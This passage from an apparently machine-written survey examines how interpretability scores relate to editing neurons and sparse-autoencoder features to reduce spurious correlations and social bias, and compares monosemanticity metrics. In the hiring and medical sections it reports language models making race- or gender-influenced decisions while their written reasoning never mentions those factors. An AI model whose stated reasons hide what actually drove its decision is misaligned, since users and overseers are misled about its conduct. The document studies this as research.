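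In the ResNet-50, choosing units worked much worse after the rotation. With 300 rotated units, worst-group accuracy was 55.8%, below the 60.2% for the full network. So some of the original neurons did separate bird from background. The check also shows that a classifier doesn't always do better with fewer inputs. In DINOv2, the rotation made much less difference, and the neurons' rankings had less spread even before it, which suggests that most of its neurons already mixed the two cues.

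A simple example shows why mixed neurons make ablation difficult. Let $c$ measure how much the bird looks like a waterbird, let $s$ measure how much water is behind it, and suppose that two neurons have the activations

$$a_1 = c + s, \qquad a_2 = c - s.$$

Ablating either neuron leaves the other, which still mixes bird and background. But a last layer that weights both neurons equally computes $a_1 + a_2 = 2c$, which cancels out the background. Retraining can therefore remove a cue that ablating neurons cannot. Both neurons might get poor interpretability scores, and discarding them for that reason would lose the information about the bird.

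Darbinyan and colleagues used this idea to improve on ablation. They trained a linear autoencoder, with labels for both bird and background, to divide the network's output into parts for the bird, the background and everything else. A classifier that used only the bird part of the ResNet-50's output had a worst-group accuracy of 78.7%. Keeping only the 20 directions with the most variance within that part raised it to 81.7%, close to the 82.9% they estimated for a classifier trained on balanced data. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* reports that whitening, which replaces the units with uncorrelated combinations of them, also improved the worst-group accuracy of deep feature reweighting on Waterbirds.

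An interpretability score could not replace the ranking by background, but it might help someone decide whether to edit neurons at all. If most of a network's neurons score badly, recombining them or retraining the last layer may be better than editing them. Darbinyan and colleagues did not score their neurons, so this is a guess.

Testing it would require a measure of how cleanly an edit removes a cue, and two papers from 2026 offer candidates. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses a toy model whose true features are known. It defines ablation specificity as the effect of an ablation on its target, divided by the average effect on every other feature. A high ratio means the ablation is selective, and a ratio near 1 means it affects other features, on average, as much as its target.

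*BiasFlow* (2026) applies a similar idea to image classifiers. It starts from a direction $w$ of length 1 that represents a labelled cue and removes that direction from the activations $z$:

$$\tilde z = z - (z \cdot w)\,w$$

The paper then compares how much accuracy falls in groups where the cue matters and in groups where it doesn't. It warns that a direction found this way may encode more than the cue. Neither measure uses an interpretability score, but comparing either one with the scores of several hundred units would show whether readable units are easier to remove cleanly.

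### Channels that hold individual training images

Editing units also assumes that some units carry the cue. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argues that part of the problem is memorisation instead. A network that relies on the background will misclassify the few waterbirds on land unless it memorises those images, and memorising them does not help it classify new ones.

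You et al. trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and zeroed the one, two or three channels with the largest weights in the network. With three channels removed, training accuracy on waterbirds on land changed by 10.7 percentage points, while accuracy on the two common groups changed by less than one point. On new images of waterbirds on land, accuracy changed by only 0.3 points. They conclude that a few channels hold much of what the network has memorised about the rare groups.

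The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so 10.7 points is six images. With three channels removed, the other rare group, landbirds on water, did not show the same pattern. Its training accuracy changed by 1.6 points and its test accuracy by 2.2. The network had also not memorised most of that group, since its training accuracy on it was only 47.8%.

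Further training, rather than the removal of channels, made the classifier less reliant on the background. At the start of each round, You et al. copied the network without the 0.01% of channels with the largest weights or gradients. They then trained the full network to give each image a representation similar to the one the copy gave an altered version of it, while still training it on the class labels. Worst-group accuracy rose from 64.0% to 80.9% on Waterbirds and from 47.0% to 57.8% on CelebA.

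This method uses cue labels to choose the best version of the network, though not to calculate the training loss. The gain depends heavily on the settings. On Waterbirds, starting the extra training ten epochs earlier reduced the improvement from 16.9 points to 1.9, and stopping it after 10 epochs instead of 20 left the network worse than before. You et al. do not report the same training without removing any channels, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on these particular channels.

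If they are right about memorisation, looking for a readable background unit would miss part of the problem. They found the channels from the channels' weights and gradients, without checking what the channels responded to. An interpretability score would not identify these channels, because it does not measure whether the network would get six particular photographs wrong without a given unit.

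## Finding and reducing social bias through units

Social bias is harder to define than the bias in Waterbirds, where everyone agrees that the background should not affect the label. A person's race, gender or age sometimes does matter. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, point out that gestational hypertension and uterine fibroids are more common among Black patients, so forcing a medical model to make the same predictions for every race could hide relevant information. But race should not affect whether a patient in pain gets medication.

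Information about a person's race or gender is also spread more widely than a pasted background. A model can infer these traits from a name, a pronoun, a college or a medical history, and different units may respond to each. SHIFT removed gender from a classifier of professions by ablating SAE features, but *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the task was too simple to validate SAEs.

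People also disagree about what an unbiased model would do. A model that invents a patient with fibroids for a textbook could pick the patient's race at random, follow the real frequencies, or leave race out. Researchers must choose one of these before they can say whether an edit reduced bias.

### Swapping activations between paired prompts

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, developed an early method for tracing gender bias to single neurons. They gave the language model GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of the next word being "he" or "she":

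$$y = \frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})}$$

A ratio of 1 would mean no preference. For this prompt, "he" had a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so $y$ was 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, which raised $y$ to 13.1. The total effect of the change, defined as $y_{\text{man}}/y_{\text{nurse}} - 1$, is about 93.

To measure one neuron's part in this, they kept the word "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron the activation it has on "man". Later layers then ran as usual. The neuron's indirect effect is

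$$\frac{y_{\text{swap}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1.$$

For example, if swapping one neuron raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21, its indirect effect would be 0.5. A reverse experiment changed the word to "man" while holding the neuron at its "nurse" activation, to measure how much of the effect bypasses the neuron.

Vig and colleagues did this for 2,873 prompts, made by combining 17 templates with 169 professions. The average total effect was 112 in the small version of GPT-2 and 0.12 in an untrained copy, so the bias came from training. Swapping a tiny fraction of the neurons had as large an effect as swapping all of them. Most of these neurons were in the embedding layer and the first layer after it.

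Because the activations it swaps in come from "man", a word that is male by definition, this method finds neurons that can carry gender, but these may not be the neurons that make the model treat nurses as women. Replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as changing the word, so the earliest layers should show large effects.

The method is also slow because it needs a separate run of the model for every neuron. Researchers therefore often use gradients to narrow down the candidates first, according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of practical uses of interpretability.

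### Bias neurons

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is in the Neurons*, used gradients to look for what they call social bias neurons. They studied BERT and RoBERTa, two models that fill in missing words, with prompts such as "The gender of this lonely person is [blank]". Let $g(w)$ be the absolute difference between the probabilities of two groups, such as "female" and "male", when a neuron has activation $w$. If $\bar w$ is the neuron's normal activation, its score is

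$$\mathrm{IG}^2 = \bar w \int_0^1 g'(\alpha \bar w)\, d\alpha.$$

IG² approximates the integral by raising the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and adding up the slopes. The exact integral equals $g(\bar w) - g(0)$, which is how much ablating the neuron would shrink the gap. IG² therefore ranks neurons by their effect on the output, regardless of whether they are interpretable.

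Liu and colleagues ablated every neuron that scored at least a fifth of the maximum. They tested the ablated model on StereoSet, a benchmark that compares a stereotyped sentence, an anti-stereotyped one and a nonsensical one. The stereotype score is how often, as a percentage, the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence than to the anti-stereotyped one, so 50 is ideal. The language score is how often it assigns a higher probability to a meaningful sentence than to the nonsensical one.

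| Model | Stereotype score before | After | Language score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56.9 | 52.8 | 87.3 | 86.6 |
| RoBERTa | 62.5 | 57.4 | 91.7 | 91.4 |
| FairBERTa (RoBERTa trained on less stereotyped text) | 58.6 | 53.4 | 91.9 | 91.1 |

The stereotype scores moved much closer to 50 with almost no loss of language ability. Targeting the gap between two groups mattered. When Liu and colleagues instead ablated all neurons that contributed to predicting either group, RoBERTa's language score fell sharply to 30.6.

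The method identified very few neurons. In BERT, the average number ranged from about one for gender to about 15 for ethnicity. Rewording a prompt left 11 of the 15 ethnicity neurons the same, but changing the pair of groups or the type of adjective left almost none in common (0.3 on average). So the method did not find a general "ethnicity bias" neuron to label and switch off.

Later results are mixed. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) found that ablating individual neurons in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 did not significantly reduce stereotypes. It suggests that the neurons are polysemantic and recommends trying SAE features instead. *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026) reduced stereotypes by suppressing neurons, but this also slightly reduced performance on tasks such as sentiment detection. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) also reports less bias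 after using gradients to choose neurons and intervening in a model's projection layer.

The most informative of the newer studies compares two ways of choosing neurons. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, tested a version of IG² that counts only pushes towards the stereotype. They compared it with a method based purely on when neurons are active. For each neuron, they measured how often it was active on text with each kind of bias and on neutral text from Wikipedia, then scaled these rates to add up to 1. If $p_b$ is the scaled rate for condition $b$, the neuron's entropy is

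$$-\sum_b p_b \log p_b.$$

A neuron active only on age-biased text has an entropy of zero, while one equally active on seven kinds of biased text and on neutral text has an entropy of about 2.08. Gamboa and colleagues selected low-entropy neurons that were most active on biased text.

They measured the results with the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), whose questions mention two people from different groups. A question might describe a grandfather and his grandson booking a taxi and ask which of them struggled with the phone. When the text doesn't give the answer, the correct response is "unknown". The bias score on such questions is

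$$s = (1 - \text{accuracy})\left(\frac{2\,n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{not unknown}}} - 1\right).$$

A model that answers "unknown" 40% of the time and picks the stereotyped person in 90% of its other answers scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. These are the average scores in English, Chinese, German and Filipino:

| Model | Original | Low-entropy neurons ablated | IG² neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
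| Gemma-3-4B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

IG² did better in every model. The low-entropy neurons are probably closer to what an interpretability score would favor, since a text's topic alone is enough to predict when they are active. But a neuron that responds to text about old age does not necessarily make the model prejudiced about it. Selecting units by their effect on the output also worked better for steering.

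A lower BBQ score does not prove that a model is fair. A badly damaged model that chose among the three answers at random would score about zero, because it would pick each person equally often. The improvement also ranged from 22% in Gemma to 85% in Llama, and German improved most in two models but least in the third.

### Steering features named for a bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested whether an SAE feature's label predicts how steering with that feature affects bias. The researchers chose 29 features of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet from a dictionary of millions. Some labels concerned age, gender, race or disability, and others concerned political ideologies, neutrality, agreement or refusal. An automated method wrote the labels from text that activated the features.

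Every test was run while steering the model with each feature. BBQ measured nine kinds of social bias, and a set of multiple-choice questions measured opinions on abortion and immigration. MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, and PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research, measured general ability.

The steering factors ranged from −20 to 20. The model's general ability stayed roughly intact for all 29 features between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside that range. In the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) describe asking the model to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and" while steering with a feature labelled "gender bias awareness". At a factor of 0, the model gave several completions, some with "he" and some with "she". At 5, it wrote "she" and explained that most nurses have historically been women. At 12, it discussed women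 in elementary teaching and never completed the sentence.

These are some of the changes that Anthropic reports as the steering factor rose from −5 to 5:

| Feature | What changed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias on BBQ | +10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias on BBQ | +13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | +50% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6% |
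| Left-wing political ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | −47% |
| Political neutrality | Anti-immigration answers | +24% |

Some features did what their labels suggest, but the feature for awareness of gender bias increased gender bias, and it changed age bias even more. The feature labelled as immigrants taking jobs changed answers about immigration by only 3.9%, much less than the anti-abortion feature did.

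Anthropic explains that the labels describe the text on which a feature is active, not the effect of amplifying it. Arad and colleagues later drew the same distinction with their input and output scores. The label "gender bias awareness" could therefore predict the feature's activations perfectly, and earn the feature a top interpretability score, without indicating how amplifying it affects age bias.

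The side effects do not necessarily mean that the features mix unrelated concepts. Durmus and colleagues found similar side effects with ordinary prompts. The model chose anti-immigration answers 51% of the time when a prompt told it to be generally against abortion, compared with 16% when told to support abortion rights. The model seems to associate the two opinions, as many people do, so even a feature that represented only opposition to abortion could shift answers about immigration.

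In steering tests, the most useful features for reducing bias were labelled "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance", rather than named for a particular bias. Steering towards either one tended to lower all nine BBQ bias scores. At a factor of 5, "multiple perspectives and balance" lowered age bias by 17%, disability bias by 7% and the overall score by about 3%, without reducing accuracy on BBQ. With 29 features, nine kinds of bias and only ten sampled answers per question, some of the smaller changes may be noise.

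### Whether units reveal what the model's words leave out

Models can make biased decisions without mentioning the bias. Karvonen and Marks (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025) asked language models to screen pairs of résumés that differed only in the candidate's apparent race or gender. With simple prompts that warned against discrimination, the models showed almost no bias. When the prompt also included a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points.

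The differences consistently favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused this, but removing it made little difference. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either as a factor.

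This is strong evidence that a model can have a bias that its words do not show. However, Karvonen and Marks found the bias by comparing decisions on matched résumés, without needing to inspect any units. This method works whenever researchers already know which attribute to vary.

Ahsan and Wallace started from a unit, which they found by training a probe to predict whether a patient was Black or white from the SAE features active on hospital discharge summaries. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the feature with the largest weight responded to terms such as "African-American", but also to cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police.

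They then amplified this feature and asked the models whether each of 500 patients was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Amplifying features for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The prompt made the models state the patient's race, and after steering they usually said "Black" or "African American", but none of their explanations gave race as a reason.

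The experiment doesn't separate race from violence. The feature is active on gunshot wounds and fights with the police, so amplifying it may have suggested violence directly. The comparison with white patients is also uneven, because Ahsan and Wallace could not find a suitable feature in the same layer and used one from a later layer.

Ahsan and Wallace got better evidence by asking the models, without steering, to invent patients with conditions that strongly activate the feature. Black patients made up 88% of the cases with a history of cocaine abuse, 85% of those with gestational hypertension and 99% of those with fibroids. The models did exaggerate the link between race and these conditions. But Ahsan and Wallace did not report the same test for conditions that don't activate the feature, and they cite earlier work that had already found this kind of bias from outputs alone.

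A model's internal activations can also differ between groups without affecting its decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave language models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or white Americans. Gemma-3-12B treated the two groups equally, but the average difference between its activations for the two groups grew from layer to layer until just before the last one.

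Under some settings, adding a multiple of this difference to the middle-layer activations reversed almost all decisions. In Gemma, moving white applicants' activations towards those of Black applicants had a large effect, while the opposite change did little. Qwen2.5-14B showed the reverse pattern. The models' ordinary decisions alone would not have revealed this asymmetry.

However, Tripathy and Buckmann added between 5 and 40 times the average difference, far more than a change of name would produce. Their result therefore shows that the direction can influence decisions, but not that it normally does. They could also make the model biased by optimising the prompt, or by training fewer than 6,000 parameters in a single layer, and both are further reasons for concern. They searched for SAE features that would explain the difference and found none, so in this case the readable units missed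 information that a simple average had revealed.

### Whether editing units reduces bias in realistic tasks

Ahsan and Wallace tested edits first on invented patients. They ablated the race feature and compared the results with adding a request to avoid stereotypes to the prompt:

| Share of invented patients who were Black | Original | Prompt against stereotypes | Feature ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
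| History of cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ablation lowered the share more than the prompt did in all three cases. Ahsan and Wallace treat a lower share as better but don't say what share would be correct. They also describe replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction without adding the error back, so some of the change may come from information lost in the reconstruction.

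Ablation hardly worked on tasks closer to medical practice. The models had to judge from real hospital notes whether a patient was at risk of a condition, or decide whether to offer pain medication in written case studies. Each case had two versions, one with a Black patient and one with a white patient. The researchers measured bias as the difference between versions in how strongly the model favored "yes" over "no", in logits (the model's raw scores for each answer). The largest difference was 0.51, for fibroids, so describing a patient as Black multiplied the odds of a "yes" by about 1.7.

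This time they ablated all the features they could find for race and ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. The bias did not change in three of the five tests. In the other two, it fell by 0.05 for fibroids and by 0.03, from 0.18, for gestational hypertension. Ablating race features in five layers instead of one did not help. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the bias in four of the five tests, though it overcorrected for cocaine abuse.

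Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be harder to separate from medical concepts in realistic notes. If so, removing every unit that carries information about race would also make the model's medical judgments less accurate.

Karvonen and Marks got much better results in hiring by editing fixed directions instead of SAE features. For each layer, they averaged the activations for two groups, such as Black and white applicants, on a separate set of artificial examples. The difference between the averages, after rescaling, gives a direction $u$ of length 1. They then changed every activation vector $v$ to

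$$v' = v - (v\cdot u - b)\,u,$$

where $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along $u$. If one group averaged 3 and the other 1, every vector would end up at 2. They did this for race and gender at every token and in every layer.

In the realistic hiring tests, the edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every case and usually to below 1. All the models had already received instructions not to discriminate, so the edit removed bias that remained despite those instructions. The edit worked even when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni network, such as Emory's or that of Morehouse, a historically Black college.

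The side effects varied by model. MMLU accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points in Mistral Small 24B and 0.5 in Gemma-2-27B, but by 1.1 in Gemma-3-27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3-12B. In early trials, setting the position along each direction to zero instead of the midpoint badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

The hiring study is the best evidence that an internal edit can reduce bias in a fairly realistic task, although its tests mostly left out the detailed job descriptions that real employers use. It doesn't show that SAE features would have failed, because the healthcare and hiring studies used different models, tasks and measures of bias, and only the hiring study edited every layer. On AxBench, however, steering with differences between average activations also worked better than steering with SAE features.

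The two studies also disagree less about prompting than they seem to. Karvonen and Marks found that anti-bias prompts work in simple settings but fail when the prompt includes realistic details about a company. Apart from the patient's notes, the medical prompts were short and included no comparable details. An anti-bias prompt that works in a laboratory test might therefore fail in a hospital.

Other researchers have reduced bias with directions. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) learned a direction for each of eight kinds of bias, using 300 examples per kind, and Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, found a gender direction without labelled data. Nguyen and Tan (2025), as cited by Karvonen and Marks, roughly halved racial bias in two small models, but their edit generalised poorly to prompts with a different format.

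### How the researchers chose their units

None of these studies used an interpretability score to choose its units. Anthropic chose features by their labels, Liu and Gamboa and their colleagues chose neurons mainly by their effect on the output, and the hiring and mortgage studies calculated directions from the differences between groups. Ahsan and Wallace came closest, since they scored their feature descriptions by detection, but they chose the main race feature by its weight in the probe and the others by reading the descriptions and checking them by hand.

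They had written new descriptions because those on Neuronpedia often didn't fit medical text. One feature described as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" was active on heart-valve replacements, and another whose description was about highways was active on terms such as "bypass". A score calculated on hospital notes should expose such mismatches, but one calculated on general web text would not.

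Filtering out low-scoring units could also hide a bias, just as it could discard mixed neurons in an image classifier. If a feature described as "African-American ethnicity" is also active on cocaine or gunshot wounds, the description does not predict that activity. The feature might therefore get a low score on medical text, and researchers might never inspect it.

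## Using the scores to compare and choose learned features

Researchers can use interpretability scores to check whether SAE features are easier to interpret than the neurons they replace. They score a layer's neurons and the features an SAE learns from that layer, then compare the two sets of scores.

Two studies of vision models compared a layer's own units with SAE features, and their results seem to disagree. Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic difference in MIS between the two. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, by Pach, Karthik and colleagues, reports MonoSemanticity scores (MS) of about 0.01 for the best neurons in CLIP and up to 1.00 for the best SAE features. Much of that gap comes from how the MS treats units that are active on almost every image.

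### How the MonoSemanticity score works

The MS uses the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The vision network DINOv2 turns each image into a list of numbers, and the similarity $s_{nm}$ of images $n$ and $m$ is the cosine between their lists. The unit's activations are rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If $\tilde a_n$ is the rescaled activation on image $n$, the score is

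$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}.$$

This is the average similarity of all pairs of images, in which a pair counts for more if the unit is strongly active on both. Suppose a feature is active on two photographs of parrots and, weakly, on one of a ruler. The other images drop out because their weight is zero. With invented similarities, the calculation is:

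| Pair | Activations | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot 1, parrot 2 | 1.0 and 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.720 |
| Parrot 1, ruler | 1.0 and 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Parrot 2, ruler | 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Total | | 0.98 | | 0.734 |

The score is 0.734/0.98, or about 0.75. If the activation on the ruler were 0.9, the score would fall to 0.35.

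The paper's preprint gives a different formula, which divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. With 50,000 images there are about 1.25 billion pairs, so the parrot feature would score less than a billionth, and no sparse feature could score near 1. The published version corrects the formula but has the same tables of scores, so the mistake was probably only in the text.

### Agreement with people

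To test the score, Pach and colleagues showed people two grids, each with the 16 images that most activated one unit, and asked which grid looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs of units, and the majority answer counted.

People agreed with the MS in 56.6% of cases when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and in every case when they differed by more than 0.8. Overall agreement was 82.8% in the published version, up from 79.0% in the preprint.

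The overall figure weights all differences between 0 and 0.9 equally. But most features have low scores, and two features picked at random from one of these SAEs typically differ by about 0.2. At that difference, people agreed with the score only about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing. The MS is good at telling very coherent features from very incoherent ones, but much less reliable for choosing between two ordinary ones.

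The study also covers only part of what the score measures. People saw each unit's top 16 images, while the score uses all 50,000. They judged only how alike those images looked and didn't have to predict the unit's activations.

A feature with a high score may still steer imprecisely. Pach and colleagues mention a golden retriever feature that could make LLaVA write about any kind of dog.

### What the MIS shows about sparse autoencoders

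Zimmermann and colleagues trained standard and gated SAEs on a layer of GoogLeNet. A gated SAE computes whether a feature is active separately from how strongly it is active. The layer's own channels had an average MIS of 0.912, and features from both kinds of SAE scored about the same, between roughly 0.90 and 0.92.

GoogLeNet was hard to improve on. It had the highest average score of the 835 networks in the survey, and this layer's activations were already fairly sparse, with only about 75 channels active at a time.

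In the same appendix, they report a clearer benefit on a layer of ResNet-50 whose units averaged 0.854. They trained SAEs with ten times as many features as the layer had units, using eight sparsity penalties. All eight scored higher than the original layer, with averages from 0.892 to 0.922. The largest gain, 0.068, is more than half the gap between the lowest- and highest-scoring networks in the survey. In the paper's main text, they mention only the lack of a systematic difference, which makes the two studies seem to disagree more than they do.

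They still differ in almost every part of their design:

| | MIS comparison | MS comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 | CLIP and three other large vision encoders |
| Activations | Channels of one convolutional layer | Output of whole transformer layers |
| SAE types | Standard and gated | BatchTopK and Matryoshka |
| Images used | The 200 most and 200 least activating | All 50,000, weighted by activation |
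| Measure of similarity | DreamSim | DINOv2 |
| Headline result | Average unit | Best unit |

The choice of images probably matters most.

### Why every CLIP neuron scores 0.01

The neurons' scores are suspiciously uniform. In every CLIP layer that Pach and colleagues tested, the neurons averaged 0.0135, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004, and the best and worst both rounded to 0.01. If the score measured how interpretable each neuron is, some neurons should have scored noticeably higher than others.

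The average similarity rose to 0.48 when a smaller CLIP model was used to measure it instead of DINOv2. It was also 0.48 for the neurons of SigLIP, a different network. The value depends on the network used to measure similarity and hardly at all on the neuron being scored. It is probably just the average similarity of two random ImageNet pictures.

The rescaling would explain this, because a transformer neuron's activations can be negative as well as positive. If they run from −5 to 5, an ordinary value of 0 becomes 0.5 after rescaling, so the neuron counts as half active on almost everything. Suppose it reaches its maximum on 50 pictures of parrots and sits at 0.5 on the other 49,950 images. Pairs of parrot pictures would make up about four millionths of the total weight, so the score would be about 0.01 however alike the parrots were. An SAE feature that responded to the same 50 pictures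 and was zero elsewhere would score close to 1.

By contrast, the MIS would compare the parrots with the images at the bottom of the ranking and could give this neuron a high score. The 835-model survey included a smaller CLIP transformer, whose units averaged about 0.80 or more. Those units came from inside the attention layers, and Pach and colleagues scored different ones, but CLIP's other neurons seem unlikely to all be as unreadable as 0.01 suggests.

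One argument for the MS is that a neuron half active on everything may carry a lot of information besides parrots, which a test of only the extremes would miss. But subtracting each neuron's usual activation before applying the score would make the comparison fairer.

### Best features and average features

A score of 1.00 also needs some care, because the widest SAEs had 64 times as many features as the layer had neurons, and so many more chances for one to score very high. These are the results for Matryoshka SAEs on the last layer of CLIP, with about 20 features active per image. Reconstruction is the share of activation variance that the SAE reproduces.

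| Features per neuron | Best MS | Average MS | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons themselves | 0.01 | 0.01 | |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 66.8% |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 74.1% |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 77.6% |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 78.2% |

Of the four SAEs, the one with the highest-scoring feature had the lowest average score. In an earlier CLIP layer, the widest Matryoshka SAE also had a best score of 1.00, but its average was only 0.03.

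Some of the extreme scores must come from features that are active on very few images. If a feature is equally active on $K$ images and silent on the rest, its score cannot be lower than $-1/(K-1)$, because there is a limit to how far $K$ directions can all point away from one another. For unequal activations, the same limit holds if $K$ is the effective number of images, $(\sum \tilde a_n)^2 / \sum \tilde a_n^2$. The lowest scores in the widest SAEs were between −0.10 and −0.14, so those features were active on the equivalent of at most about eight to eleven images. A perfect score might also come from a feature that is active on only two, nearly identical photographs.

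The SAE with as many features as neurons gives the best evidence that SAEs help, because it doesn't benefit from having more units. About 90% of its features scored higher than the original neurons. Some of that gain comes from the rescaling, since sparse features are zero on most images and neurons are not. The gain on ResNet-50 doesn't have this problem, because the MIS compares only the extremes for neurons and features alike.

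Neither study compared its SAEs with ones whose directions stayed close to random, although such SAEs had scored almost as well as trained ones in a language model. A higher score therefore shows that the features are more readable than neurons, but not that training found the directions the network uses.

### Comparing neurons and features in language models

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, made a similar comparison for Gemma-2-2B and for an 8-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Their score measures how well a unit's activations separate labelled classes, such as four topics of news article. Let $f_i$ be the distribution of the unit's activations on class $i$, let $M$ be the average of the $k$ distributions, and let $H$ be entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The unit's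 separability is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}.$$

It is 0 if the unit behaves the same way on every class and 1 if the distributions never overlap. These are the averages over all units in Gemma's last layer:

| Units | Active per token | News topics | Emotions | Encyclopedia categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | all | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 |
| 16,000 features | 285 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 |
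| 16,000 features | 116 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 |
| 65,000 features | 197 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 |
| 65,000 features | 93 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 |

Features scored higher than neurons on all five datasets and in both models, and for a given dictionary size the sparser SAE always scored higher. But part of this advantage may come from a rule that automatically gives a perfect score of 1 to any unit whose activations all fall on one class. A feature active only once in the dataset would therefore get a 1, and sparser SAEs probably have more such features.

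A unit can also have high separability while responding to several concepts. For example, a unit with an activation of 1 on sport, 2 on business, 3 on world news and 4 on technology would score 1, although it responds to all four topics. Fereidouni and colleagues argue that a unit may still count as monosemantic if its activations for different concepts are clearly distinct. This is a looser definition of the word than the one behind the MS or the MIS.

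They then tested whether separability predicts how precisely an edit can remove one class. They measured precision as the fall in accuracy on the target class minus the average fall on the other classes. One of their edits multiplies each activation $x$ by $1 - \pi_i(x)$, where

$$\pi_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_m f_m(x)}$$

is the probability that an activation of this size came from the target class $i$. The edit therefore suppresses a unit only where its activation is typical of that class. On news topics, its precision was 0.35 with neurons and 0.60 with the sparser set of 65,000 features. In Gemma, features did better than neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons.

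With ordinary ablation, features did better in only 19 of 40 cases. Ablating the features most active on one part of speech, such as nouns, reduced accuracy on the other parts of speech just as much. More separable units seem to help mainly when the edit takes the size of the activation into account.

Separability and precision had a correlation of 0.77 for the average of the partial edits. This is some of the best evidence that a score based on activations can predict a practical result, although each data point is a whole layer on one dataset. The data also mix neurons with features, so some of the correlation may only reflect that features did better than neurons on both measures. In DeepSeek, however, these edits raised perplexity at least 11 times as much with features as with neurons on every dataset.

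### What sparsity costs

Making an SAE sparser usually raises its interpretability scores but leaves more of the network's activations unexplained. Pach and colleagues varied the number of features active per image in a Matryoshka SAE on CLIP's last layer:

| Active features | Reconstruction | Average MS | Best MS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 | 0.79 |
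| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 | 0.90 |

The paper labels these SAEs as having 16 features per neuron, but the label is probably wrong, because the row for 20 active features matches the paper's results for one feature per neuron.

With one active feature, the SAE has the highest scores but leaves more than two-thirds of the variance unexplained. It must represent each image with a single feature. The images assigned to a feature look alike, so the MS is high, but an image of a dog on a beach can be assigned to a dog feature or a beach feature, not both. Pach and colleagues chose 20 active features as a compromise.

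The MIS benefited less from extreme sparsity. In the ResNet-50 layer, the average rose from 0.892 to 0.916 as the number of active features fell from 233 to 99, then stayed between 0.915 and 0.922 as the number fell to 35. Someone choosing an SAE by its MIS would have little reason to go below about 100 active features in that layer.

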